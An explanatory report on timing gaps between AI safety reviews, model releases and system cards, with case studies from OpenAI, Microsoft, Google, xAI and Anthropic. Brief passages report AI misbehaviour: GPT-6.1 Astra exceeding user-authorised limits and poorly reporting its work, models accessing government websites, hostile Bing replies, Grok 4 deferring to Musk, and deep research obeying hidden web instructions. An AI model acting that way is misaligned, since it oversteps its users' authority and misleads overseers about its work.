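- The sign-off is a second one. A committee may approve a model in February and again in March for a new product or region, and the auditor may have found only the March record.
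- The approval is under another name, such as an internal code name, or someone with delegated authority gave it outside the committee.
- Someone entitled to decide ruled before release that the snapshot didn't need a new review.
- The "release" was an older, already reviewed snapshot that engineers put back into service after a fault.
- Someone misread a date. 03/04/2026 is 4 March to most Americans and 3 April to most Europeans.

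A late system card can also have a harmless explanation. The company may have posted it earlier at a different web address, or met its legal deadline with a separate report.

When two records conflict, the PCAOB expects the auditor to do the work needed to resolve the conflict and to consider what it means for the rest of the audit. A company's explanation is much stronger if it comes with a record from before the release.

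Research on clinical trials suggests how hard it can be to tell a correction from a cover-up. Registries let researchers update a trial's start date, so a late registration can later look timely. Holst and Carlisle (2024), in *Trials that turn from retrospectively registered to prospectively registered*, downloaded the full version history of 11,908 trials registered in 2015. In 235 (2.0%), researchers registered the trial after it started and later changed the start date, which made the registration appear to come before the start or on the same day. Papers had been published on 113 of these trials. None mentioned the change, and 12 described the trial as registered in advance.

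Holst and Carlisle had expected more than 5%, and they found no evidence that any of the changes was intentional. A researcher may have replaced an estimate with the actual date. But in 67% of the 235 trials, the change came after the trial was over, compared with 9% of other late-registered trials whose start dates changed. This suggests that some researchers moved the date to satisfy a journal or a regulator. One weakness is that when a start date gave only a month, the study compared only the months and counted a tie as on time, so a trial that started on 3 March and was registered on 28 March would pass. That is reasonable for a program sorting thousands of trials, but someone checking a few model releases can leave such a case undetermined and look for better evidence.

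For model releases, the auditor has to use its own documents to explain each changed date. If the company moves a release date from 2 March to 6 March, outsiders who saved the original page can ask why.

If no explanation accounts for a gap, the report should give the dates and the evidence for them. For Birch, the auditor could write that production logs show a partner's customers had the model from 10 February, and that the committee approved it on 17 February. The company should see that sentence before publication, because its staff may know of an earlier sign-off that the auditor missed.

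## Releases said to have gone ahead without a finished review

Journalists covering real disputes about unreviewed releases have relied mostly on user posts, anonymous sources and testimony from a lawsuit, all weaker evidence than Birch's logs and minutes. These sources can show that people used a model before anyone approved it, but they rarely show the approval date. The two best-known disputes concern versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and a safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft, its main commercial partner.

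### GPT-4 in Bing in India

Microsoft described this Deployment Safety Board in a 2023 paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit. The two companies set up the board's procedures in 2021 and agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's "first release or downstream deployment". Staff prepared detailed documents for the board on how they had identified, measured and managed the risks. Microsoft then reviewed the finished product separately. In the paper, Microsoft names GPT-4 as one of the models the board reviewed, but doesn't give the date of the review.

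The events in India, as far as the public knows them, happened in this order:

- In late 2020, Microsoft began testing a chat feature in India, as it told Semafor in February 2023.
- In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Indian users of its search engine, Bing, who didn't know which model they were using. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises an investigation by the *New Yorker*, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without the joint board's clearance.
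- On 23 November 2022, a user complained on Microsoft's support forum that an AI chatbot called "Sidney" was misbehaving.
- In February 2023, Microsoft opened its new Bing chatbot to a limited group of users, some of whom got similarly hostile replies. People then noticed the old complaint, as Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported.
- On 14 March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 under its own name and published a system card for it.
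- Microsoft's spokesperson Frank Shaw told the *New York Times* that the Indian tests hadn't used GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had. Madhyamam places the confirmation after the *New Yorker* article, which appeared in April 2026.
- On 7 May 2026, Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the board had evaluated it.

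The complaint is public and dated, and Microsoft now accepts that it used GPT-4. Microsoft's confirmation, as Madhyamam reports it, was only about the model. The claim that the board hadn't approved the test depends on Campbell's sworn testimony and the *New Yorker*'s sources.

Of the three dates, outsiders knew only the publication date and, roughly, the release date. The complaint shows that people in India could use the chatbot by 23 November 2022, but it doesn't show that the chatbot was running on GPT-4 that day. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive responsible for Bing, wrote in February 2023 that "Sydney" (the more usual spelling of the code name) had been running in several markets for a year, and the name had probably covered more than one model. If the user was talking to GPT-4, the system card came at least 111 days after the release. Even then, the card may describe a later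 snapshot than the one used in India, in which case the Indian version never had its own card.

Microsoft's statement to Semafor made the model harder to identify. The company said that in late 2020 it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models". That could be true without identifying the model it tested in 2022. Reporters who ask which model a company tested should therefore ask about a particular week.

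If Campbell is right, the review gap was negative, but nobody outside the two companies can calculate its length because outsiders have never had the review's completion date. A journalist could safely write that Microsoft has confirmed the test and that a former OpenAI employee testified that it came before the board's evaluation.

Campbell also testified that this version of GPT-4 didn't pose a huge risk, but she thought OpenAI needed reliable safety procedures before the technology became more powerful. Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness, and her admission that the model was fairly safe didn't help them much, so the rest of her account is somewhat easier to believe. But TechCrunch's report doesn't explain how she knew the order of events, and she may have learned it from colleagues.

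The 2023 paper has the board reviewing models before any "downstream deployment", and Bing's users were members of the public. Microsoft could argue that a test on some of its users wasn't a release, but the paper gives little support for that. The rule may have been worded differently in 2022, though. Microsoft may also have seen GPT-4 as an update to a two-year-old test that began before the board existed. That would explain how staff skipped the review unintentionally, but it fits poorly with the report that OpenAI had advised against the test.

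The usual way of finding unreviewed releases is to list every model on the company's own production servers. At OpenAI, that might have missed this model, because Microsoft was offering it through its own search engine. OpenAI would have needed either Microsoft's logs to find it or a technical way to stop Microsoft from using a model until the board had approved it.

### How OpenAI's directors found out

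OpenAI's board of directors, which is separate from the Deployment Safety Board, apparently heard about the test by chance. Madhyamam reports that someone told Tasha McCauley, a director, about it informally after a board meeting. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hadn't mentioned it during the meeting. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

It isn't clear how much Altman knew at the time. Madhyamam reports both that OpenAI had advised against the test and that its leadership didn't hear about the test when it happened. Both can be true if the advice came from more junior staff, or if Microsoft appeared to accept it and then ran the test anyway. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, says that Altman failed to tell the directors about the test, which suggests he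 knew about it at some point.

Hagey also reports that in the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Hagey's report is based on insiders' accounts, not a court finding. The example shows why an auditor needs a separate record for each approval, since a general assurance that the board approved "the enhancements" could hide two that it hadn't approved.

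The directors were supposed to oversee the company, but they seem to have learned about the unapproved deployment in India much as a journalist might. TechCrunch counts the test among the warning signs that led them to dismiss Altman in November 2023. He returned within days, and McCauley and Toner left the board.

### The disputed exemption for GPT-4 Turbo

The second dispute is about whether Altman falsely claimed that a model didn't need a review. On 6 May 2026, the jury in Musk's lawsuit watched a recorded deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, when a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had told her the truth, she answered "no". She had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI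 as its general counsel in 2021. By her account, the model then went through the board's review.

The next day, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo presented a more serious version of the claim, that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, without a safety review and had falsely told others it didn't need one. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reports that this was one of the assumptions Molo asked an expert witness to accept, so it isn't evidence that it happened.

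Murati and Molo were almost certainly talking about the same model. The *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever* (1 October 2025) links their accounts. Before Altman's dismissal, Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, wrote a 52-page memo for the independent directors. One section was headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB" (the Deployment Safety Board). When OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy questioned him about that section, she called the episode "the Turbo matter" and asked whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. Murati's testimony involves the same three people and the same claim about the DSB. If there were two models, Altman would have had to make this claim to her twice, and she would have had to check it with Kwon both times.

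Sutskever's answers add little support to either version. He said he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the board. All the screenshots in that section of his memo had come from Murati, and he hadn't spoken to Kwon. He had believed at the time that he knew Altman's position on the review, but testified that he had only known it second-hand. His memo and Murati's testimony therefore shouldn't count as two independent sources for what Altman said.

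Murati is the only witness in these accounts who describes Altman's statement first-hand. She now runs a rival AI company, so she may have a reason to make OpenAI look bad. But Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors to justify his dismissal more fully. She also testified that the model was eventually reviewed, which made her account less damaging than Molo's.

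The two versions agree that Altman wrongly claimed an exemption, but they seem to disagree about whether a review took place. These accounts give no date for the board's decision, and a reliable record of it could settle the dispute. Developers got access to a preview of GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November 2023. If the board approved the model before that date and no outside customer had it earlier, Molo's version is wrong. If the board approved it afterwards, both versions could be partly right, because the model went through the board, as Murati said, but OpenAI released it before the review was finished.

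An auditor would also ask for the advice from OpenAI's legal department, including Kwon's emails from the weeks before the launch, and for the rule that specified who could exempt a model. If the rule didn't allow lawyers to do so, even a genuine exemption from them wouldn't have been enough.

OpenAI's lawyers responded to the memo mainly by showing how little of it Sutskever had checked. They also got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company. Neither point shows what Altman told Murati. When Altman testified on 12 May, Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati and others to attack his credibility. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* quotes his general reply: "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

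David Schizer, the expert who heard Molo's assumptions, is a former dean of Columbia Law School. He said that if those assumptions were true, a nonprofit's board couldn't accept Altman's conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he had no first-hand knowledge of the events. But his reasoning doesn't depend on who paid him. A company that tolerates skipped reviews whenever the model turns out to be harmless won't have an effective rule when it develops a dangerous model.

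The trial did not settle whether OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a review. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) explains that the jurors didn't rule on the merits of his complaint. The jury's role was advisory, but DW reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims, while Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. A ruling on the merits might not have settled the order of the dates either, because the main question in the case was whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission.

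### GPT-4o and the one-week review

Even if a record shows that the Deployment Safety Board approved GPT-4 Turbo in time, the review may not have been thorough. Lopatto, who covered the trial live, reported that Toner said in her deposition that the board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. The best-documented complaint about a hurried review concerns a later model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024.

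The main account is a 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, which the Sun Journal republished. It relies on three anonymous people familiar with the matter, an anonymous representative of OpenAI's preparedness team (which tests models for severe risks), and a company spokesperson. None of them spoke under oath, but they agree on the central fact that the team evaluated GPT-4o in a single week.

The preparedness representative said he had realised in April that time would be tight. He and company leaders, including Murati, agreed that if the tests showed anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. In the weeks before the launch, his team rehearsed the tests and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready when the final model arrived, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team also warned the Safety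 Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before testing began. One of the anonymous sources complained that the company had planned the party before it knew whether the model was safe, and said, "We basically failed at the process."

The preparedness representative disagreed in part. He said a week had been enough to complete the tests but the timing had been "squeezed", and that afterwards the team had said, "Let's not do it again." The spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. She said the company had done extensive internal and external testing and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

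The sources in this account complain about how long OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o took, which the review gap doesn't measure. Nobody in the account claims that OpenAI launched the model before finishing the tests. Suppose a company finishes training a model on 3 May, tests it until 10 May, approves it on 12 May and releases it on 13 May. The review gap is +1 day. It would still be +1 day if the company had finished training in early March and spent two months on the tests, with the same approval and release dates.

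To find out whether a review was rushed, an auditor needs two other lengths of time: from the day the final snapshot was ready to the day its tests ended, and from the day the decision-makers received the results to the day they decided. McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers publish how long staff had to interpret the results, which would give outsiders part of this information. GPT-4o's system card came out months after the May launch, so readers couldn't have used it to judge the timing then anyway.

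A short review can miss problems even if staff complete every planned test. An odd result late in the review may require a new test or another expert, and there may be no time for either. Decision-makers also have less time to notice that a test was badly designed. A team with two days left may feel it has to either call an ambiguous result alarming or let it pass, when it would normally investigate further.

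But a week isn't always too short. Automated tests can run quickly, and a team that has rehearsed and booked its evaluators may do more in a week than an unprepared team does in a month. The earlier version of GPT-4o had also been tested, so the team presumably had some idea of what to expect. A minimum review period would be easy to check, but a company could meet it without reading the results. It would be more useful to ask whether the team had time to repeat a test that went wrong, and whether anyone asked for more time and didn't get it. In this case employees complained about the schedule, and the preparedness team didn't want to repeat it. Both are good reasons to think the review was too short, although they don't show that it missed a danger.

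The fallback plan was a sensible precaution because it made the new version easier to reject. Reviewers are under heavy pressure to approve a model if the only alternative is to cancel a launch that employees are already planning to celebrate. With a tested substitute ready, they could reject the new version and the company could still launch on the planned day. However, the plan covered only results that were alarming enough to act on and that arrived before the launch. If OpenAI had used the plan, an auditor would also have needed to find a sign-off for the earlier version.

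### Astra and the model that OpenAI held back

Judging by the public dates, OpenAI appears to have handled GPT-6 Astra better in 2026. The company warned about critical cyber capabilities on 7 August and confirmed them on 1 September. The first customers got access on 3 September, almost four weeks after the warning and two days after the confirmation.

OpenAI published these findings as it went along, so it would be hard for the company to backdate them. Anyone with an archived copy of the August post can show that OpenAI had raised the concern before the launch. This is much better evidence than a system card's claim that the review finished on time, because the reader doesn't have to trust the company about when it reached the finding.

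But as with the Indian test, outsiders don't know when the review was completed, because neither finding was a decision to release the model. Leadership probably approved the release before 3 September, since the company was discussing the danger so openly that launching without approval would have been a strange risk.

Less than four weeks later, OpenAI decided not to release the next version. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that the company confirmed the decision on Monday 28 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* broke the story. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of what users had authorised and for how it reported its work to them. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within those limits and stopping it from giving up too easily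 on difficult tasks. The new model persisted better than earlier ones.

Holding a model back suggests that the company's review can stop a launch, which a series of on-time approvals can't show. The evidence is stronger if the company lost something by doing so.

It's difficult to check how much safety influenced the decision. Jain's statement, as CBS News quotes it, includes no test scores and doesn't explain what standard the model had to meet or who decided that it had failed. OpenAI had other reasons to hold the model back. Customers may not want a model that exceeds its instructions and describes its work badly, however safe it is. The company was also under public pressure because it had disclosed only days earlier that its models had accessed information on two US government websites. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and the company could have acted for all of these reasons. The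 *Wall Street Journal* reported the decision first, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI would have announced it otherwise.

Outsiders can check part of the claim by watching for GPT-6.1 Astra in OpenAI's model lists and changelogs or on its cloud partners' pages. If it doesn't appear, OpenAI probably didn't release it under that name. Outsiders can't rule out that a few customers had early access, or that OpenAI will later release a similar snapshot under another name. They also can't tell how much OpenAI's staff use the model, since the company could use it internally without releasing it to the public.

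An internal auditor could compare the test results with any standard OpenAI set before it ran the tests. If OpenAI wrote the standard down in advance and the model missed it, the safety explanation would be much stronger. The outside organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November might be able to make the same comparison, because OpenAI promised them access to model checkpoints and evaluation data. They could do so only if OpenAI kept the shelved version and counts it as part of what it agreed to share.

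## System cards published after release

Outsiders can rarely tell when a company carried out its safety review, but they can often find the dates of a model's release and its system card. The table shows the number of days between those two dates for eleven releases. A positive number means the card came out after the model.

| Model | Release | System card | Gap in days | What the developer said |
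|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | +87 | It had tested the model before launch |
| Deep research (OpenAI) | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | +23 | It had reviewed the model before launch, then tested it further before widening access |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Late March 2025 | Between 9 and 17 April 2025 | About +21 | It had tested the model before release, and a fuller report would follow |
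| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | None planned | None | It was "not a frontier model" |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | None by 17 July 2025 | Undetermined | Nothing about a card, but an adviser said xAI had tested the model |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 0 | No delay to explain |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 19 February 2026 | February 2026 | −18 to +9 | Card gives only the month |
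| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 16 April 2026 | 16 April 2026 | 0 | No delay to explain |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 19 May 2026 | May 2026 | −18 to +12 | Card gives only the month |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 24 July 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 0 | No delay to explain |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1 September 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 0 | No delay to explain |

The first five rows are cases from 2024 and 2025 that drew public complaints. Cards published on time were left out, so these rows can't show how common delays were. The other six rows are main frontier releases since late 2025 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI that have a firm release date and at least a known month of publication for the card. These were included whether or not the card was late.

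That rule excludes GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6, which have firm release dates but no firm card dates, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, which have firm card dates but no firm release dates. Meta has no row in the table. The rule would also exclude any model that never got a card, so the lower half of the table probably makes the industry look better than it is.

The zeros also rest mostly on the companies' own dates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated 24 July, which matches the release date in the company's API documentation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 is dated 1 September, and 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model* confirms that the model launched that day but not that the card was published then. The evidence for Claude Opus 4.7 is slightly better, because All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*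 reports that Anthropic published the 232-page document alongside the model's general release. An archived copy of each card from launch day would be stronger evidence than any of these.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, though it presented the model as its most capable yet. On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told *Fortune* that the company had done "pre-release testing" and that a safety report and model cards were "forthcoming". A week later there was still no card, and *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described the promises that Google appeared to have broken.

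The clearest of these was the White House commitment of July 2023. Google had agreed to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the current state of the art. Each report was to cover Google's safety evaluations, the model's limitations, its effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. In October 2023 Google had also accepted a G7 code of conduct that calls for public reporting of a model's capabilities and limits. At Seoul in 2024 it promised to explain whether governments and other outsiders take part in its risk assessments. Nolan and Kahn asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google didn't answer in its statement.

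Google had published a six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro by 17 April, about three weeks after releasing the model. It called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). It promised a more detailed technical report once it made the final version of the model fully available, and later published a longer report.

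Google's argument about timing was reasonable, because none of the commitments set a number of days, but its argument about the model's status was much weaker. The White House pledge covered public releases, whatever the company called them. Members of the public could already use the model through Google AI Studio and Google Labs, with some limits, and Google was offering it widely to American college students. It did so while calling the release "experimental" at first and a "preview" by mid-April, which suggests that the real release was still to come. Google's boast about benchmarks also makes it hard to argue that the model wasn't powerful enough for the pledge to apply.

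Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called the card "meager" and saw it as part of a race to the bottom on safety. He pointed out that it lacked important results, such as details of attempts to get the model to give instructions for biological weapons. He suggested that Google might not have finished its safety tests, even by mid-April, or that it might have finished them and adopted a policy of withholding the results until all its users had the model.

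The second explanation fits the evidence better. It agrees with Google's plan to publish the fuller report alongside the final version, while the first would mean that the spokesperson's statement of 2 April was misleading. A company can have many reasons for leaving existing results out of a card. However, the statement was only about testing. Even if it was true, Google could have finished its tests before the launch without anyone having signed off on the release.

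Google also told *Fortune* that it would publish its fuller safety report "once per model family". Bankston worried that this might leave out versions that Google later fine-tunes for uses such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original. Publishing one report per family would also make the dates misleading. If a company publishes a family report in June and releases a coding version in August, the publication gap is about −60 days. The report looks early, but it can't contain any tests of the coding version unless that version already existed in June.

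### What a late card shows about the review

OpenAI gave a fuller account of its review for deep research, a tool that searches the web for several minutes and writes a long report. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) announced the tool on 2 February for subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan. OpenAI published the system card 23 days later, the day the tool began to reach subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan (Willison, 2025). The gap is therefore +23 days for Pro users and zero for Plus users. The table uses +23 because Pro users got access first.

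OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) claims that the company finished "rigorous safety testing, Preparedness evaluations and governance reviews" before the launch to Pro users. The company then used the time before the wider release for more human and automated testing of selected risks. This claim is more useful than Google's because it covers governance reviews as well as tests, and specifies which launch they preceded. An auditor could check it by looking for a sign-off dated before 2 February.

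The delay still left the first users without information. A web page may contain hidden instructions that a tool like this obeys. In OpenAI's text-only tests, such attacks worked up to 4.04% of the time on a version without the extra safety training, but at most 0.51% of the time on the version that OpenAI launched. The card, published on 25 February, doesn't say when OpenAI ran these tests, so readers can't tell whether it had the results before Pro users got the tool.

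OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) is dated 87 days after the model's release. Some of the tests in the card took place after the launch, because Stein-Perlman (2024), in *GPT-4o System Card*, noted that the outside evaluators METR and Apollo tested the model when it was already in use. This doesn't prove that OpenAI's own review was unfinished at launch in May, unless OpenAI had made the outside tests a condition of release.

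Extra safety work may also explain part of the 87-day delay. Neowin's *Inside GPT-4o* reports that OpenAI did more work on the safety of the model's audio abilities, including the risks of identifying speakers or generating someone's voice without permission. OpenAI had held back some multimedia features at launch, so parts of the card may describe features that most users didn't have in May. But people who used GPT-4o for text also waited 87 days for the text results, which OpenAI could have published separately.

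The card opens by stating that OpenAI thoroughly evaluates new models before deploying them. This describes the company's usual practice, so it is weaker than the claim about deep research, which is about a particular launch.

A late system card doesn't show when the review took place, but the length of the delay is still weak evidence about the review. A committee that approved a release properly should have had test reports, which staff should be able to turn into a short public document within days. A wait of several months suggests that the reports weren't in good shape or that nobody treated publication as urgent, though legal checks or slow outside evaluators could also explain it.

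A company could remove most of this doubt with one sentence on how long its staff had to interpret the results, as McCaslin and colleagues propose. Any statement about the time available meets their minimum, and a rough figure, such as a date range or a number of days, earns full credit. Readers would learn more about the review from a card published three weeks late with the sentence "the team had the results from 3 to 14 March" than from a punctual card without it.

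### Models with no card: GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

OpenAI decided not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. Kahn and Nolan report that OpenAI did publish one for those two models. OpenAI's argument is fairly good, because the White House commitment applied to models more powerful than the state of the art, and if OpenAI had tested a stronger model and found its risks acceptable, a weaker one was less likely to pose unexpected risks.

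However, OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. OpenAI's tests had found that GPT-4o posed certain risks, though below the level at which the company would have withheld it. Without a report, outsiders can't know whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level. The results for o3 are only indirect evidence, since a model can be worse at mathematics but better at some dangerous task, or more willing to help with it. A short card with the main test scores would have settled the question with little effort.

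The argument would also be weaker today, because California's law bases the reporting duty on computing power. A developer can't avoid that duty by pointing to a stronger model of its own.

xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report and gave hardly any official explanation. It didn't reply when Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked whether a system card existed or would appear. The claim that xAI had tested the model for safety came mainly from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI. He wrote on X that the company had run "dangerous capability evals", but he gave no results. xAI hadn't made the White House commitments, but it had signed the Seoul commitments, which include transparency about risk assessments.

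Hendrycks was in a position to know whether xAI had tested the model, and there is no particular reason to disbelieve him. But he didn't say which version was tested, when, what the results were, or whether anyone at xAI could have stopped the launch because of them. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the missing report "reckless" and asked whether xAI had done the tests properly and whether the results showed a need for more safeguards. Marks works for a competitor, but a system card is supposed to answer his questions.

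Soon after the launch, users found that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own on political subjects. When users asked for its surname, it could search the web and answer "MechaHitler", a name from a viral meme about an earlier version. xAI changed the model's instructions and published the changes. A test for help with weapons wouldn't detect either failure, so neither contradicts Hendrycks. But they suggest that xAI's testing before release, whatever it covered, missed some behaviour that ordinary users found quickly.

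The table's information on Grok 4 ends on 17 July 2025, the day Nolan's article appeared. If xAI published a system card after that, the card was late, and the gap runs from the model's release to the day the card went online.

### Punctual cards that change or describe another version

A system card published on launch day can still be wrong or incomplete. Some tests may have used a different snapshot of the model, as Google disclosed for Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI warns in its deep research card that exact figures for the model in use may differ from those published. Companies also often revise their cards, usually within days.

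Anthropic lists changes made after publication at the front of each card, and most are trivial. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has entries for 6, 10 and 17 February, including a test score corrected from 70.7% to 70.6%. But one entry narrows the card's description of a commitment. The first version said the commitment covered "all future models exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities", and the revision added "frontier" before "models". Anthropic explained that it was matching the original wording, which is a good reason, but until then readers saw a broader promise than the company had made. On 10 February Anthropic also added links to a separate report, published that day, on the risk of sabotage by the model. Since the card had already been revised on 6 February, it was out at least four days before a major part of the risk documentation.

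Other corrections affect how to read a result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 first listed a limit of one million tokens (small pieces of text) for the model on one test. Six days after the card's date, Anthropic corrected this to an unlimited budget. A larger budget can raise a model's score, so anyone who compared models during that week may have drawn the wrong conclusion. Anthropic also fixed a typing error in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, changing "Claude Opus 4’s ability" to refer to Opus 4.5. Until then, a careful reader might have wondered which model the passage was about.

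OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 is dated 23 April 2026. ConductAtlas has a copy with a note that OpenAI updated the card the next day to describe the safeguards for developers using the model through the API. That information was on time if API access began on 24 April, but up to a day late if access began on 23 April, and the card's date alone would not show the delay.

Developers sometimes revise a system card without noting the change. The web version of the deep research card is still dated 25 February 2025, but one of its tables lists the three risk categories from the framework OpenAI published that April. The text describes the four older categories, including persuasion, which OpenAI dropped in April. Someone probably added the wrong table when the company moved its cards to a new site. The error did no harm, but the contradiction is the only sign that the page has changed since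 February.

OpenAI also uses addenda, which are short supplements to an existing card. Its *Deployment safety* page lists one for GPT-6.1 Terra under the card for GPT-6 Astra. Comparing dates for GPT-6.1 Terra requires the addendum's own date, which the list doesn't give. Using the Astra card's date would make Terra's documentation appear to predate the tests it reports.

Anyone keeping a table like the one above should use the date of the system card's first public version, save a copy of that version the same day, and record substantial revisions in a separate column.

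### How often developers report results late

The best available figures on late reporting come from a study of social impact. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, found that 87% of developers' own evaluations came out with the model and 13% came out later. Searching between July and October 2025, they collected 186 reports that developers had published at release and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. Annotators then scored each report on seven topics:

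- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content
- unequal performance for different groups of people
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content

A score of 0 means the report contains no evaluation of the topic, 1 means a vague mention, 2 means concrete results with little about the method, and 3 means enough detail to understand the results properly. Second annotators independently scored 390 items to check the scores.

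The 87% represents 1,302 items and the 13% represents 191. Multiplying 186 release reports by seven topics gives exactly 1,302, so that figure appears to include every topic in every report, even where the developer reported nothing. For example, only 8% of the release reports covered working conditions, yet all 186 seem to count towards the total for that topic.

The study's quarterly averages allow a rough correction. Across all 1,302 items the average score is about 0.56. Since even a vague mention scores at least 1, no more than about 56% of the items, or 730, can contain any evaluation. If all 191 later items do contain one, the share reported at release is at most

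730 / (730 + 191) ≈ 79%

so at least a fifth of the evaluations came out after the model. The true share is probably higher, because many of the release reports scored 2 or 3 on some topics, which leaves fewer items to make up the average.

Neither percentage shows how often system cards are late, because the study counts individual evaluations rather than cards. A developer may publish a card on time and add another result a year later. The study also left out tests for dangers such as biological weapons, which matter most to a release decision. Reuel and colleagues call their findings on late reporting preliminary because they had few cases. Their sample also favours well-known models.

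Reuel and colleagues give several examples of long delays. OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after releasing the model, and environmental figures for Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large took between six months and a year and a half. Reuel and colleagues point out that by then, people had already chosen their models without this information. They also found that late reports tend to be more thorough than those published at release, though the Gemini 2.5 Pro report came three weeks after the model and was only six pages long.

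### Whether delays have shortened since California's law

Cards seem to come out faster since January 2026, when SB 53 began requiring a public report by the time of deployment. Four of the six models in the lower half of the table have a gap of zero. The two Google cards are at most 9 and 12 days late, if the printed months are right. All three measured gaps from before the law took effect are longer than 12 days.

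But those earlier models are in the table because their cards were late or missing, so any normal set of releases would look good beside them. Comparing each company with its own earlier releases is fairer. Google improved from about three weeks to at most 12 days. OpenAI went from 87 days to 23 and then, in 2026, to zero. But Kahn and Nolan reported on 17 April 2025 that OpenAI had already published its safety report on o3 and o4-mini, models it had released the day before. So OpenAI could publish within about a day of release more than eight months before the law took effect. Anthropic has no earlier row, so its three zeros can't be used to measure a change.

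The timing also doesn't separate the law's effect from that of other pressures. Google and OpenAI both faced embarrassing coverage in 2025, and the European code of practice gave developers another reason to have their documents ready at launch. Some evidence suggests that legal duties matter. A company employee told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often happen only if they help to sell the product, affect business figures, "or if regulation forces us". But this was one person talking about social impact, months before SB 53 took effect.

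No published study seems to have compared the gaps between release and system card before and after the law. A good study would need exact dates for every release by each company for a year or two on either side of January 2026. It would also need a comparison group, such as models trained with too little computing power for the law to cover. If cards came out faster only for the covered models, the law would be the likely cause. Sorting the models would be hard, since many developers don't disclose how much computing power they used.

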